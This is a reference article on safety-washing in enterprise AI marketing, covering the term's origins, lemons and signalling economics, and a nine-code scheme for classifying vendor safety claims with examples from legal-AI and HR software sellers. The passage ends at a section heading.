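# Measuring safety-washing in enterprise AI marketing and procurement claims

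## What safety-washing is and why buyers find it hard to spot

Safety-washing is misleading people into thinking that an AI product or company is safer, or takes more care over safety, than the evidence shows. The term is modeled on greenwashing, which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product or company is. A developer of large AI models can safety-wash in what it tells governments and the public. A small software firm can also do it when selling a chatbot to a bank, where someone must decide, mostly from the seller's own material, whether to use the chatbot with customers.

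Suppose a vendor writes on its web page: "Our assistant is safe by design, blocks 99% of attacks, makes fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers, is ISO/IEC 42001 certified and complies with the EU AI Act." ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and the EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The sentence reads as one assurance but contains five claims. The vendor may have excellent evidence for one and none for another.

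### Where the word came from

Adam Scholl proposed the term in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl based the idea on the oil company Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and, according to a book Scholl cites, has spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. As the field drew more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their work as helpful to it. The post's one AI example was a new company that was training models to operate every available software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted to knowing the company's plans only from its website. Most business buyers also depend largely on what a company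 says about itself.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter on the post remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter. Scholl had searched for it beforehand and found little.

Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, has a fuller definition: misleading people into thinking that products or practices are safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not so. Vaintrob listed four tactics, without claiming that the list was complete:

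- choosing whichever approach to safety suits the company and concentrating on that
- saying "safety" while meaning other things the public might want from an AI, such as freedom from bias or hateful language
- starting or enlarging a safety team and showing it off to the press, but giving it little power
- promoting the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy

Vaintrob was writing about companies that build powerful AI, but most of the list also applies to enterprise sales. A vendor can publish the one test its product passes. It can respond to a question about wrong answers with a data security certificate, or appoint a head of responsible AI who has no authority to delay a release. Ridicule is probably less common in a sales deck, since the buyer has just asked about safety.

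Vaintrob's wording, "when this is not the case", would require a critic to know how safe the product is. An outsider can instead measure the claim against the evidence, which requires less knowledge.

### AI washing and ethics washing

AI washing is overstating how much AI a product or company uses, or what that AI can do. The research firm Gartner (2017) used the term for vendors who applied the AI label "a little too indiscriminately", two years before some popular accounts say it originated. By 2026 journalists were also using it for employers who blame layoffs on AI. Safety-washing differs from AI washing in marketing because it plays down what a product might do wrong, though the same brochure can do both.

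Ethics washing is closer to safety-washing. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. Their main example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, after criticism of its membership. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were due to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's engineers were free to ignore. DataEthics' *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation* summarises a further worry of Ben Wagner, an early critic, that companies could use talk of ethics to get around regulation.

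A company that advertises a powerless safety board is engaged in both ethics washing and safety-washing. But ethics washing concerns an organisation's professed values, and many safety claims are not about values. "Blocks 99% of attacks", for example, is a numerical claim about a product.

Biddle and colleagues also had to decide whether washing requires a bad motive. Some of the definitions they reviewed were based on intentions, some on behaviour, and some on both. They chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. The same choice makes sense for safety-washing, where a marketing team that sincerely misreads its engineers' test report misleads the buyer as much as one that lies.

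The word has other uses too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies it to research that presents gains in general capability as gains in safety. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished forum draft, applies it to governments because the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit had only one paragraph on "trust and safety".

### What "safe" can mean in a sales document

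Buyers find safety-washing hard to spot largely because "safe" can refer to at least six properties in a sales document, and a product can have any one of them without the others.

| What "safe" may mean | What the seller is asserting | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Outsiders cannot trick the product into breaking its rules | It gives honest users wrong answers |
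| Few errors | Its answers are rarely wrong in ways that do harm | It obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document |
| No bias | It treats groups of people alike | It is equally wrong about everyone |
| Data security | Customers' data stays where it belongs | It gives bad advice from well-guarded records |
| Legal compliance | It meets the duties the law imposes | It fails in a way the law does not cover |
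| Control of dangerous capabilities | It will not help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack | It misquotes the refund policy |

The fictional vendor's sentence covers attacks, errors and legal compliance, but not bias, data security or dangerous capabilities. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fits none of the rows, because the standard concerns how the company runs its AI work and does not measure how the assistant behaves. "Safe by design" might mean any or all of the six.

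Researchers do not agree on what "safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus about which topics belong to the field, and argue that it should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), want to return the word to safety engineering, where an international standard defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". In that sense, safety can only be judged for a particular system in a particular use. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no single test covers all vehicles. Khlaaf and Myers West's paper is a polemic about military AI, and they mainly fear that borrowed engineering vocabulary will lead officials to approve systems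 with only a "veneer of safety". But their point about context also applies to a bank, where evidence that an assistant is safe for drafting marketing emails does very little to show that it is safe for explaining loan terms.

This disagreement complicates Vaintrob's complaint about companies that say "safety" when they mean lack of bias. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view, these companies are using the word correctly. A vendor misleads when it answers a buyer's question about one property with evidence of another, or when its wording encourages the buyer to assume all six properties.

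### Who makes the claims, and where

Four kinds of company make safety claims to business buyers. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe their models, often in a system card, a published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Application vendors build products on those models and may repeat the developer's results, even though the developer never tested the vendor's product. Sellers of filtering tools, which screen what goes into a model and what comes out, tend to quote the share of attacks their tools stop. Consultants vouch for their own methods or for the vendor they recommend.

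Anyone can read a web page or a system card, but sales decks, answers to a buyer's security questionnaire and tender documents usually reach only one customer, so rivals and researchers are unlikely to see exaggerations in them.

Buyers can also end up making safety claims themselves. A bank that copies its vendor's assurance onto its own website, for example, is making a claim whose evidence it may never have seen. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026), the Sydney adviser and former lawyer Mark Neely argues that any organisation offering AI to its customers makes implied promises about accuracy, fairness and care in its terms, marketing and sales decks. He wrote after eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The allegations were untested at the time.

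### Lemons

Many buyers lack staff who could check a seller's safety claims. In a 2017 Gartner survey, more than half of respondents named a shortage of staff skills as the top challenge in adopting AI. This is weak evidence about buyers today, because the survey is old, had 83 respondents and asked about adopting AI, not vetting it. Even skilled staff could check only part of what a seller claims, because the seller knows which tests it ran, which results it left out and what other customers have complained about, and the buyer doesn't.

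Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what such an imbalance can do to a market, using the example of second-hand cars (a lemon is a bad one). The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical market with three equally common kinds of AI vendor, each selling a year's use of an assistant.

| Vendor | Worth to the buyer | Lowest price the vendor will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $100,000 | $80,000 |
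| Middling | $70,000 | $60,000 |
| Careless | $40,000 | $20,000 |

If buyers could tell the vendors apart, all three vendors could agree on a price with a buyer. But all three claim on their websites to be "safe by design", a phrase any vendor can use. A buyer who cannot distinguish them will pay at most their average worth, $70,000. The careful vendor cannot sell at that price and leaves. The average worth of the remaining two is $55,000, which is too little for the middling vendor, so it leaves too. Only the careless vendor is left, selling at $40,000 or less. Akerlof showed that with a finer range of qualities, the bad can keep driving out the slightly better until no market exists.

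Real markets are less bleak than this, partly because of guarantees, brand names and licensing, which Akerlof discussed. A well-known vendor has a reputation to lose, but this only helps if buyers find out which products are bad, and rare failures are hard to detect. Suppose a careful vendor's assistant makes 1 severe error per 100,000 answers and a careless vendor's makes 7.5. In a trial of 5,000 answers, the buyer has about a 95% chance of seeing no severe errors from the careful vendor's assistant and about a 69% chance of seeing none from the careless vendor's.

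### Signals

Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, studied how sellers of good products can convince buyers of their quality. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary, the better-informed side takes a costly action that conveys its information credibly. Spence used education as an example. An employer can learn something about a person's ability from a degree, even if the degree taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get. A signal works only if it costs the bad seller more than the good one, by enough to make imitation unprofitable.

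This example leaves out the middling vendor but keeps the same prices and error rates. The buyer expects to ask the assistant 20,000 questions a year, and a vendor can promise to pay $50,000 for each severe error. The careful vendor expects 0.2 severe errors a year, so the promise would cost it an average of $10,000 a year. The careless vendor expects 1.5, so its average cost would be $75,000. Buyers would pay $100,000 to a vendor who makes the promise and $40,000 to one who does not. These prices ignore the value to buyers of any payments for errors.

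The careful vendor then clears $10,000 by promising, which is $100,000 less its $80,000 minimum price and the $10,000 cost of the promise. Without the promise, it cannot sell at all. The careless vendor would clear $5,000 with the promise and $20,000 without it, so it doesn't promise. Buyers are therefore right to read the promise as a sign of care.

Suppose the promise is replaced with a badge that any vendor can buy for $10,000. The careless vendor makes a profit of $70,000 with the badge and $20,000 without it, so it buys one. Once both vendors display the badge, buyers will pay only the average value of the two products, $70,000, and the careful vendor is priced out again.

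A buyer can judge an assurance by asking how difficult or risky it would be for a careless company to offer the same one. Any company can easily call its product "safe by design". Letting outsiders test the product and publish whatever they find is riskier for a company with something to hide. The promise to pay works only if the buyer notices the errors and the contract defines "severe". A certificate may resemble either the promise or the badge, depending on how hard it is for a careless company to get one.

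### Whether anyone can fall short of a standard that nobody has agreed

A reader of Vaintrob's post argued that safety-washing is harder to identify than greenwashing. An auditor can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is much harder to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The reader feared that the term "safety-washing" would be used to attack anyone with a different view of the best approach. Vaintrob accepted the point but somewhat doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane farming is as settled as the reader implied.

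The objection has force. Khlaaf and Myers West make the related point that international efforts have yet to agree on how much risk from AI is tolerable. People also misuse accusations of this kind. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes how condemnation of ethics washing led to a habit of trivialising ethics itself. Commercial rivals have their own reasons to make the accusation. In September 2026 Uljan Sharka, founder of the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). This is a competitor's accusation and should not be counted as a finding.

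A buyer can still check a claim against its own wording and evidence without settling what AI safety requires, just as a shopper can find out whether a bottle contains recycled plastic without a theory of the sustainable economy. For Biddle and colleagues, ethics washing likewise depends on whether a company's conduct matches the commitments it has signalled, whatever the merits of those commitments. A buyer who doubts the fictional vendor's 99% figure can ask what the vendor counted as an attack, how many attacks it tried and on which version of the assistant. The buyer can also check whether a certification body issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and what scope the certificate states. If the vendor can't produce test results, the 99% figure is unsupported, though it may still be true.

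This reply is little help with "safe by design", which sets no terms that anyone could check. An analyst would code that claim as vague, one of nine codes for defective claims. The reply doesn't settle how large a gap between claim and evidence counts as washing, a question that Biddle and colleagues also set aside. A product can be unsafe even if every claim about it is accurate, because the vendor chose what to claim and may have chosen what was easy. A reckless company that never mentions safety is not safety-washing, but a buyer considering its assistant still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for the job.

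## Extracting and classifying safety claims

To compare a claim with its evidence, a buyer needs the seller's exact words, not a summary, because a single qualifier can determine how much the seller has promised. LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools, has advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" (a hallucination is a falsehood that an AI system presents as fact). The promise would be much bigger without the word "linked".

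### Collecting the claims

An analyst should decide which documents to read before opening any of them. For a single purchase, these might be the product's web pages, press releases, the system card, the sales deck, the seller's answers to the security questionnaire and the draft contract. To compare several companies, the analyst needs the same kinds of document from each. Otherwise a company that publishes a lot will seem to make more bad claims than one that publishes little.

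The analyst then records every safety claim in those documents, including the ones that look fine. Researchers on greenwashing have worked this way in shops. For TerraChoice's *The "Six Sins of Greenwashing"* (2007), a Canadian environmental marketing agency sent teams into six large stores to record every environmental claim they saw on a product. For each claim the teams noted the product, what the seller claimed, any supporting information and any pointer to more. An AI claim needs a longer record, because software changes and because sellers tell different audiences different things. For one of the fictional vendor's claims, the record might look like this:

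| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "blocks 99% of attacks" |
| Speaker | The vendor |
| Product and version | "Our assistant"; no version given |
| Audience | Business buyers |
| Channel | Product web page |
| Evidence cited | None |
| Qualifiers and footnotes | None |
| Copy saved | 3 December 2026, as a PDF with the page's address |

The saved copy matters because sellers revise their pages. When LexisNexis launched its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, on 25 October 2023, it promised "fully encrypted, secure interactions with accurate results in seconds" in the launch release (LexisNexis, 2023). Serena Wellen, then the company's vice president of product management, was more guarded in a 2024 web page, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*. She wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy. An analyst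 who had saved only the later page would have no record of the earlier promise. Spoken claims are harder to record, but a buyer can write one down after the meeting and ask the salesperson to confirm it by email.

The product field keeps a claim about one product from being applied to another. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and money, lists on its compliance page five products or product groups that one security questionnaire covers. A buyer of any other Workday product would learn little from the answers.

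Footnotes and nearby explanations also belong in the record. In its 2010 study, TerraChoice treated any literature that came with a product as part of the claim, and its researchers followed up any website or helpline mentioned on the packaging. This is fairer to the seller than judging a headline alone. Pictures belong in the record too, because a shield or seal beside a product's name can suggest protection or approval.

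### Splitting a passage into single claims

Two statements need separate entries if one could be true while the other is false. By that rule, the fictional vendor's sentence contains five single claims:

1. Our assistant is safe by design.
2. Our assistant blocks 99% of attacks.
3. Our assistant makes fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers.
4. Our assistant is ISO/IEC 42001 certified.
5. Our assistant complies with the EU AI Act.

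Repeating the subject in each claim shows that, in the fourth, the vendor attributes the certificate to the assistant, although the standard is for companies. The analyst should keep "our assistant" rather than change it to "our company", because a reader of the web page would see the original wording. The analyst should also keep the third claim whole, because "fewer than 1 error" without "severe" or "per 100,000 answers" is a different claim.

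The phrase from the LexisNexis launch release contains separate claims about encryption, security, accuracy and speed. Speed is excluded because it is not a safety claim. An engineer could check the encryption claim in an afternoon, but "secure" could refer to almost anything. "Accurate results" takes up only two words of a long sentence, but it is the claim that matters most to a lawyer about to file a brief.

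### The seven sins of greenwashing

After listing the claims, the analyst has to sort them by what, if anything, is wrong with them. Greenwashing researchers have done this for longer than anyone in AI. TerraChoice found six patterns in the claims it studied in 2007 and called them "sins". It added a seventh, false labels, in 2009.

| Sin | What the seller does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | Calls a product green because of a few attributes and ignores other important ones | Paper from a well-managed forest, with no mention of the mill's pollution |
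| No proof | Offers no easily accessible evidence or reliable certificate | Tissues with an unproved percentage of recycled content |
| Vagueness | Uses a term so broad that buyers will probably misunderstand it | "All-natural", which arsenic also is |
| Irrelevance | Makes a true claim that doesn't help anyone choose | "CFC-free", when the law already bans CFCs |
| Lesser of two evils | Praises a product for being better than others in a harmful category | Organic cigarettes |
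| Fibbing | Makes a false claim | Energy Star registration that the product doesn't have |
| Worshipping false labels | Gives the impression of an outside endorsement that doesn't exist | A home-made seal |

TerraChoice bought one such "certification" mark online for $15.

The largest of the studies is TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010). Between March and May 2010, researchers visited 19 stores in Canada and 15 in the United States and recorded 12,061 environmental claims on 5,296 home and family products. Two analysts judged each product independently, the project lead settled their disagreements, and the principal researcher rechecked a random 5% of the analyses. Overall, 4.4% of the products had no faults, compared with more than 30% of those certified under programmes based on ISO 14024, an international standard for environmental labels.

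That gap is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because TerraChoice accepted a reliable certificate as proof of whatever the certifier had verified, which made the "no proof" test easier for certified products to pass. Even so, as many as 70% of them had some fault.

The 95% figure also depends on how failures were counted. A product failed if any one of its claims failed any one of seven tests, and the average product carried 2.3 claims. The same method would be harsh on AI vendors, who often put many claims on one page. Suppose 80% of vendors' claims are sound, each web page contains five claims, and the faults are spread at random. Only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the pages would be free of faults. A fifth of claims would be faulty, but two-thirds of pages would contain at least one faulty claim, so it is best to report both numbers.

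### Companies, products and pictures

TerraChoice studied only products. Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, distinguish misleading people about a product from misleading them about a company. In their product example, ten LG Electronics refrigerator models carried the US government-backed Energy Star label without meeting its efficiency standard. In their company example, General Electric advertised its environmental work under the name "Ecomagination" while lobbying against new clean air requirements.

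Researchers also separate misleading claims from misleading presentation, such as a forest on the label of a bottle of bleach. Crossing the two distinctions produces a grid with four cells, which works equally well for AI. These examples are invented:

| | Claim | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "Blocks 99% of attacks" | A padlock icon beside the chat window |
| Company | "Safety comes first in everything we do" | A photograph of a safety team that has no say over releases |

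The grid is useful for checking that an analyst has looked everywhere. It does not identify what is wrong with a claim.

Delmas and Burbano define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. They sort companies into four groups by whether they perform well and whether they talk about their performance. A "vocal green" firm performs well and advertises it, a "silent brown" firm performs badly and keeps quiet, and only a firm that performs badly but advertises good performance is a greenwasher.

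Applied to AI, this definition, like Vaintrob's, would require the analyst to know how safe the product is. It would also miss false claims by good performers, since a vendor with an unusually safe assistant could invent its 99% figure and still count as "vocal green". Codes that compare a claim's wording with its evidence avoid both problems, although a buyer can't use them to work out which product is safest.

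### Nine codes for AI safety claims

The nine codes below are this reference's adaptation of the TerraChoice list, and nobody has yet tested them on a large sample. Each code comes with a question for an analyst to ask about a single claim.

| Code | Adapted from | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Vagueness | Could two informed people agree on what would prove the claim wrong? |
| Unsupported | No proof | Has the seller failed to produce evidence when asked? |
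| Overextended | Hidden trade-off | Does the wording cover uses, users or conditions that the evidence does not? |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevance | Could every lawful competitor truthfully make the same claim? |
| Poor comparison | Lesser of two evils | Is the rival unnamed, weak or tested differently? |
| Borrowed authority | False labels | Does the seller imply an approval that nobody gave, or that doesn't cover this product? |
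| False | Fibbing | Does reliable evidence contradict the claim as worded? |
| Substituted meaning | New | Is the evidence about a different kind of safety from the one claimed? |
| Outdated | New | Is the claim or its evidence about a version no longer on sale? |

The "hidden trade-off" category changed most in the adaptation. For TerraChoice, it meant praising one environmental attribute and ignoring the others. With AI, a seller's evidence can also cover too narrow a range of users, uses or conditions. "Lesser of two evils" became "poor comparison" because an AI tool can look good beside a weak rival, just as organic cigarettes look good only beside other cigarettes.

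Substituted meaning needs its own code because "safe" has so many senses. The scheme also has a code for outdated claims because a vendor can replace the model inside an assistant after the sale, and claims about the old model may not be true of the new one.

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) has the closest recent list, which matches six kinds of AI washing with greenwashing counterparts: invented AI, exaggerated capability or autonomy, vague terminology, token features, omitted limitations, and "ethics/trustwashing", such as publishing an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. Most of these concern how much AI there is and what it can do, so the list is too coarse for sorting safety claims. But it includes omissions, which the nine codes don't cover because they apply only to claims a seller has made. Analysts should record important limitations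 that the seller left out separately from the coded claims.

### The codes applied to real sellers

Nearly all of the following examples come from sellers' own pages or press releases. Coding a claim is a judgment about its wording, not a finding that the company is dishonest or its product unsafe.

In a press release of 12 June 2025, Workday (2025) quoted its chief responsible AI officer on "the innovative, trustworthy products our customers expect". "Trustworthy" is vague because no test could prove it wrong. Lawyers call some praise of this kind puffery. A 2026 remark by Sean Fitzpatrick, LexisNexis's chief executive for legal products, is borderline. He said that legal AI must produce work that lawyers can "verify, defend and trust". "Trust" is as vague as "trustworthy", but "verify" has some content because a lawyer can see whether each answer comes with a source to check. The analyst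 can split the phrase and code only "trust" as vague.

One example of an unsupported claim is the legal AI company Casetext's 2023 statement that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Casetext explained that CoCounsel was limited to reliable legal databases, which is a reason to expect fewer errors but does not show how many it makes. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected this and similar statements from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that none of the companies had given clear evidence for them. They did not test CoCounsel, so the claim was unsupported in 2024 but may have been true. The "unsupported" code is premature when evidence exists that the analyst hasn't read. For example, Workday's compliance page links to an outside assessor's attestation about its AI governance, and the right entry is "not yet examined" until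 the analyst has read it.

Magesh and colleagues tested three other legal tools on 202 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. Thomson Reuters had written in 2023 that its Westlaw service had "checks and balances that ensure our answers are grounded in good law". Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about a third of the questions, and in one answer it attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules. "Ensure" allows no exceptions, so "false" is a fair code for that claim, at least for the version the researchers tested.

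Thomson Reuters wrote in the same sentence that it avoids hallucinations. This claim is harder to code because "avoid" might mean "never produce" or "mostly prevent". One of the company's executives also seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false answer. Under the narrow meaning, the researchers' error rate doesn't refute the claim. An analyst should settle what the seller meant before coding the claim as false.

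The claim of "accurate results" in the LexisNexis launch release was overextended. It covered the whole of an answer, but Wellen's later page limited the company's guarantee to linked citations and advised users to check any citation without a link. Delmas and Burbano describe a similar dispute over disposable plates that Kmart sold as biodegradable. The plates might have broken down in compost, but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2009 that customers' rubbish typically went to places where they would not. Wellen's phrase "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" is a borderline case because only the easily missed word "linked" states the limit. Coding the phrase as overextended seems harsh on a page that explains the limit, as Wellen's did, but would be fair on a sales slide that carried the phrase alone.

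Wellen also wrote that the links ground the tool's responses in resources "that can be relied upon with confidence". This is substituted meaning, because a working link is evidence that a document exists, but a lawyer needs to know whether the document supports the answer. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

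A LexisNexis release of 10 December 2025 comes close to the same fault. LexisNexis (2025) wrote that its encrypted system "ensures enterprise-grade data privacy protections for confident access to general purpose models". Encryption is good evidence of privacy but not of accuracy, so the coding depends on which of the two customers are meant to be confident about. The sentence appears under the heading "Security and Privacy by Design", which suggests the company meant privacy, so the analyst should leave it uncoded.

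The AI equivalent of "CFC-free" is a statement that a product isn't illegal. The EU AI Act bans certain practices for everyone, including some kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, systems that detect employees' emotions at work (European Commission, 2025). The chatbot maker Amio declares that its product "does not fall under any prohibited category", and BAUER GROUP's *Prohibited Practices* makes the same claim about all its current and planned products. Every lawful competitor could write this, so it is irrelevant to choosing between products.

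Both statements come from compliance documents, though, where ruling out the banned practices is a sensible first step. Amio also places its chatbot in the category that has transparency duties, which is useful to a customer. Imagicle, a maker of business communications software, provides even more useful information by classifying each of its products separately and noting that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. OpenAI writes that it has technical safeguards related to the banned uses. Customers can use a general-purpose model in many ways, so a buyer could reasonably want to know what those safeguards do. The code should be reserved for sellers who present mere compliance with the law as a selling point.

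Wellen introduced the 100% figure with the words "Unlike other vendors". This is a poor comparison because she named no vendor at that point and described no test that LexisNexis and its rivals had all taken. Even an accurate comparison may not help a buyer much. Magesh and colleagues found that the legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that they ran without access to a legal database. A seller could quote that result truthfully, but a law firm whose alternative is an experienced researcher with an ordinary database needs a comparison with that researcher.

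In a June 2025 release, Workday announced "two highly respected third party accreditations" and then called both "certifications". One was an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The other was an outside assessor's attestation that Workday's programme was in line with the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. A hurried reader could conclude that NIST had certified Workday. That would be borrowed authority, though a mild case, because the release also describes the attestation correctly. In a separate blog post, Workday explained that both accreditations concerned its governance.

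The software company Dayforce announced the same two achievements on 10 February 2026. Its *Trustworthy AI* (2026) uses "certification" for the ISO standard and "attestation" for the NIST framework. The title refers to "aligning governance", so it would be unfair to code it as implying that somebody had tested the AI itself, though its opening words might suggest this.

A copy of a LexisNexis web page saved in February 2026 still advertised the "new" Lexis+ AI, with "linked hallucination-free legal citations", a claim that was by then more than two years old. Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis announces new capabilities for Lexis+ AI including RAG enhancements* had reported the addition of new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and in 2026 LexisNexis launched a successor product. The word "new" is clearly outdated, but classifying the citation claim as outdated depends on whether LexisNexis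 has tested the current version.

Critics can make outdated claims too. Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates between 17% and 33% for the legal tools, and they warned that LexisNexis had released a second generation of its tool since their test. If a rival quoted those rates in 2026 to describe the current Lexis product, its claim would deserve the same code.

### Claims by consultants and auditors

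The Workday release also quotes people from the two firms that assessed the company. Mandy Pote of Coalfire said Workday had supplied "clear documentation and evidence to substantiate its AI risk practices". Danny Manimbo of Schellman called his firm Workday's "trusted partner" in achieving the ISO certificate and said Workday "continues to set the standard for responsible AI in the technology sector".

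The same nine questions apply to these statements, but the record should name the assessor as the speaker and Workday as the publisher. Pote's statement is fairly specific, and a buyer could ask to see the documentation. Manimbo's makes a comparison with a whole industry, but Schellman's certificate came from assessing one company, so the comparison is weak. The phrase "set the standard" is also vague. Many readers will give an auditor's praise more weight than the company's own, so it needs at least as much care.

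Consultants who recommend or install AI products also make claims. For example, a firm that promises to make a client's AI "audit-ready" should have to explain which audit it means.

### When two codes fit

When a passage fits more than one code, splitting it again often solves the problem. For example, one sentence contains both a comparison ("Unlike other vendors") and an absolute claim ("100% hallucination-free linked legal citations"), which can be coded separately.

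If two codes still fit, the analyst can choose the main one in this order:

1. If nobody could test the claim, it is vague, and the remaining questions have to wait until the seller defines its terms.
2. If reliable evidence contradicts the claim, it is false, whatever else is wrong with it.
3. If the seller implies an approval that it doesn't have, the code is borrowed authority.
4. If the seller has produced no evidence, the claim is unsupported.
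5. If there is evidence but it doesn't match the claim, the code depends on what would repair it. An overextended claim needs more evidence of the same kind, from more users or conditions. Substituted meaning calls for a different kind of evidence, and an outdated claim needs a new test or new wording.
6. If the claim is accurate and well supported but doesn't help a buyer choose, it is irrelevant or a poor comparison.

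The distinction between false and borrowed authority follows TerraChoice's practice. TerraChoice classified a maker's false statement that its product was Energy Star registered as "fibbing" and a home-made seal that only looked official as a "false label".

When a claim fits two codes, the analyst should record both but count only the main one. The shares will then add up to 100%, as they did in TerraChoice's 2007 study, where hidden trade-offs made up 57% of the claims and missing proof 26%. In the 2010 study, a product could be counted in several categories, so the percentages add up to far more than 100% and are hard to compare with the 2007 figures.

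The classification must also include a category for claims with no fault and another for claims the analyst hasn't resolved. Without them, the analyst would have to record every claim as some kind of fault. Only one or two of the fictional vendor's five claims warrant a fault code before the vendor has answered any questions.

| Single claim | Entry for now | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe by design | Vague | The vendor lists the harms that the design prevents |
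| Blocks 99% of attacks | Unresolved | No test results: unsupported. A test with only one kind of attack: overextended |
| Fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers | Unresolved | A test on last year's model: outdated |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certified | Borrowed authority, as worded | The vendor names the company as the certificate holder and shows a valid certificate |
| Complies with the EU AI Act | Unresolved | The vendor has checked only that the assistant isn't a banned practice: overextended |

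### Missing proof and falsehood

In Trellis' *Is TerraChoice Greenwashing?*, the sustainability journalist Joel Makower attacked TerraChoice's 2010 study for counting companies as greenwashers when their claims were true but inadequately backed up. He thought greenwashing should mean something worse. TerraChoice named no products, so he could not be sure which it had condemned, but he suspected that they included, for example, those with SC Johnson's Greenlist labels, because the company awarded the labels to itself. Greenlist was nevertheless a serious programme that had won a presidential award for green chemistry.

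TerraChoice's president, Scott McDougall, told Makower that naming companies would distract from the study's lessons and probably encourage a "witch hunt". Makower replied that even disguised examples would have helped. He also pointed out that TerraChoice and its new owner, UL Environment, sold the verification services that a frightened marketer would want to buy. Makower disclosed that his own employer had a partnership with UL Environment on unrelated work.

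His point about unproved claims is a good one, but the published figures limit how much it could change the result. TerraChoice found missing proof on 70.1% of products and vagueness on 67.3%. If it had dropped the "no proof" test, at least 67.3% of the products would still have failed for vagueness. The headline figure might have fallen from 95% to nearer two-thirds, which is a big change but would still have left most products at fault.

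In 2007 TerraChoice recorded "no proof" when its researchers found no evidence in the store or on the product's website. This test is probably less reliable for AI, because vendors often show test reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. An analyst who looked only at web pages would mark claims about many well-tested products as unsupported. The analyst should ask the seller for evidence before marking a claim unsupported, allow a fixed time for a reply, and record "no public evidence" in the meantime.

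Missing evidence and falsehood need separate columns because a claim can lack evidence without being false. One column records whether the seller has published evidence, supplied it on request, failed to supply it when asked, or not yet been asked. The other records whether independent evidence confirms the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open. An unsupported claim will usually be open in the second column.

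European regulators counted claims in roughly this way for the European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021), in which national authorities examined 344 online claims that already looked dubious. In 59% of cases, the trader had provided no easily accessible evidence. In a separate overall assessment, the authorities had reason to believe that 42% of the claims might be false or deceptive. So at least 17% of the claims lacked easily accessible evidence but were not suspected of being false or deceptive. These figures do not describe green claims in general, because the authorities examined only dubious ones.

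In the TerraChoice study, the share of products with a hidden trade-off fell from 71.3% in 2009 to 27.4% in 2010. TerraChoice attributed this at least partly to a change in how it had defined and applied the category. It still reported that greenwashing was declining, because the share of fault-free products had risen from under 2% to almost 4.5%. A more lenient definition of one of the most common faults could have produced some of that rise, even if companies hadn't changed what they wrote on their packaging. The 2010 report also gives two figures for false labels, 30.9% and more than 32%, without explaining the difference.

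An analyst can avoid most of this trouble by publishing the codebook, with its definitions, test questions and borderline cases, and keeping it unchanged throughout the comparison. If a definition has to change, the analyst should recode earlier claims and publish both sets of results. Two people should code each claim separately, since they could reasonably disagree on several of the judgments above. The published results should quote the claims with their dates and vendors' names, so that vendors can dispute the coding and readers can check it. An analyst who sells AI audits or works for one of the vendors should disclose that next to the results.

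## Deciding how much proof a claim needs

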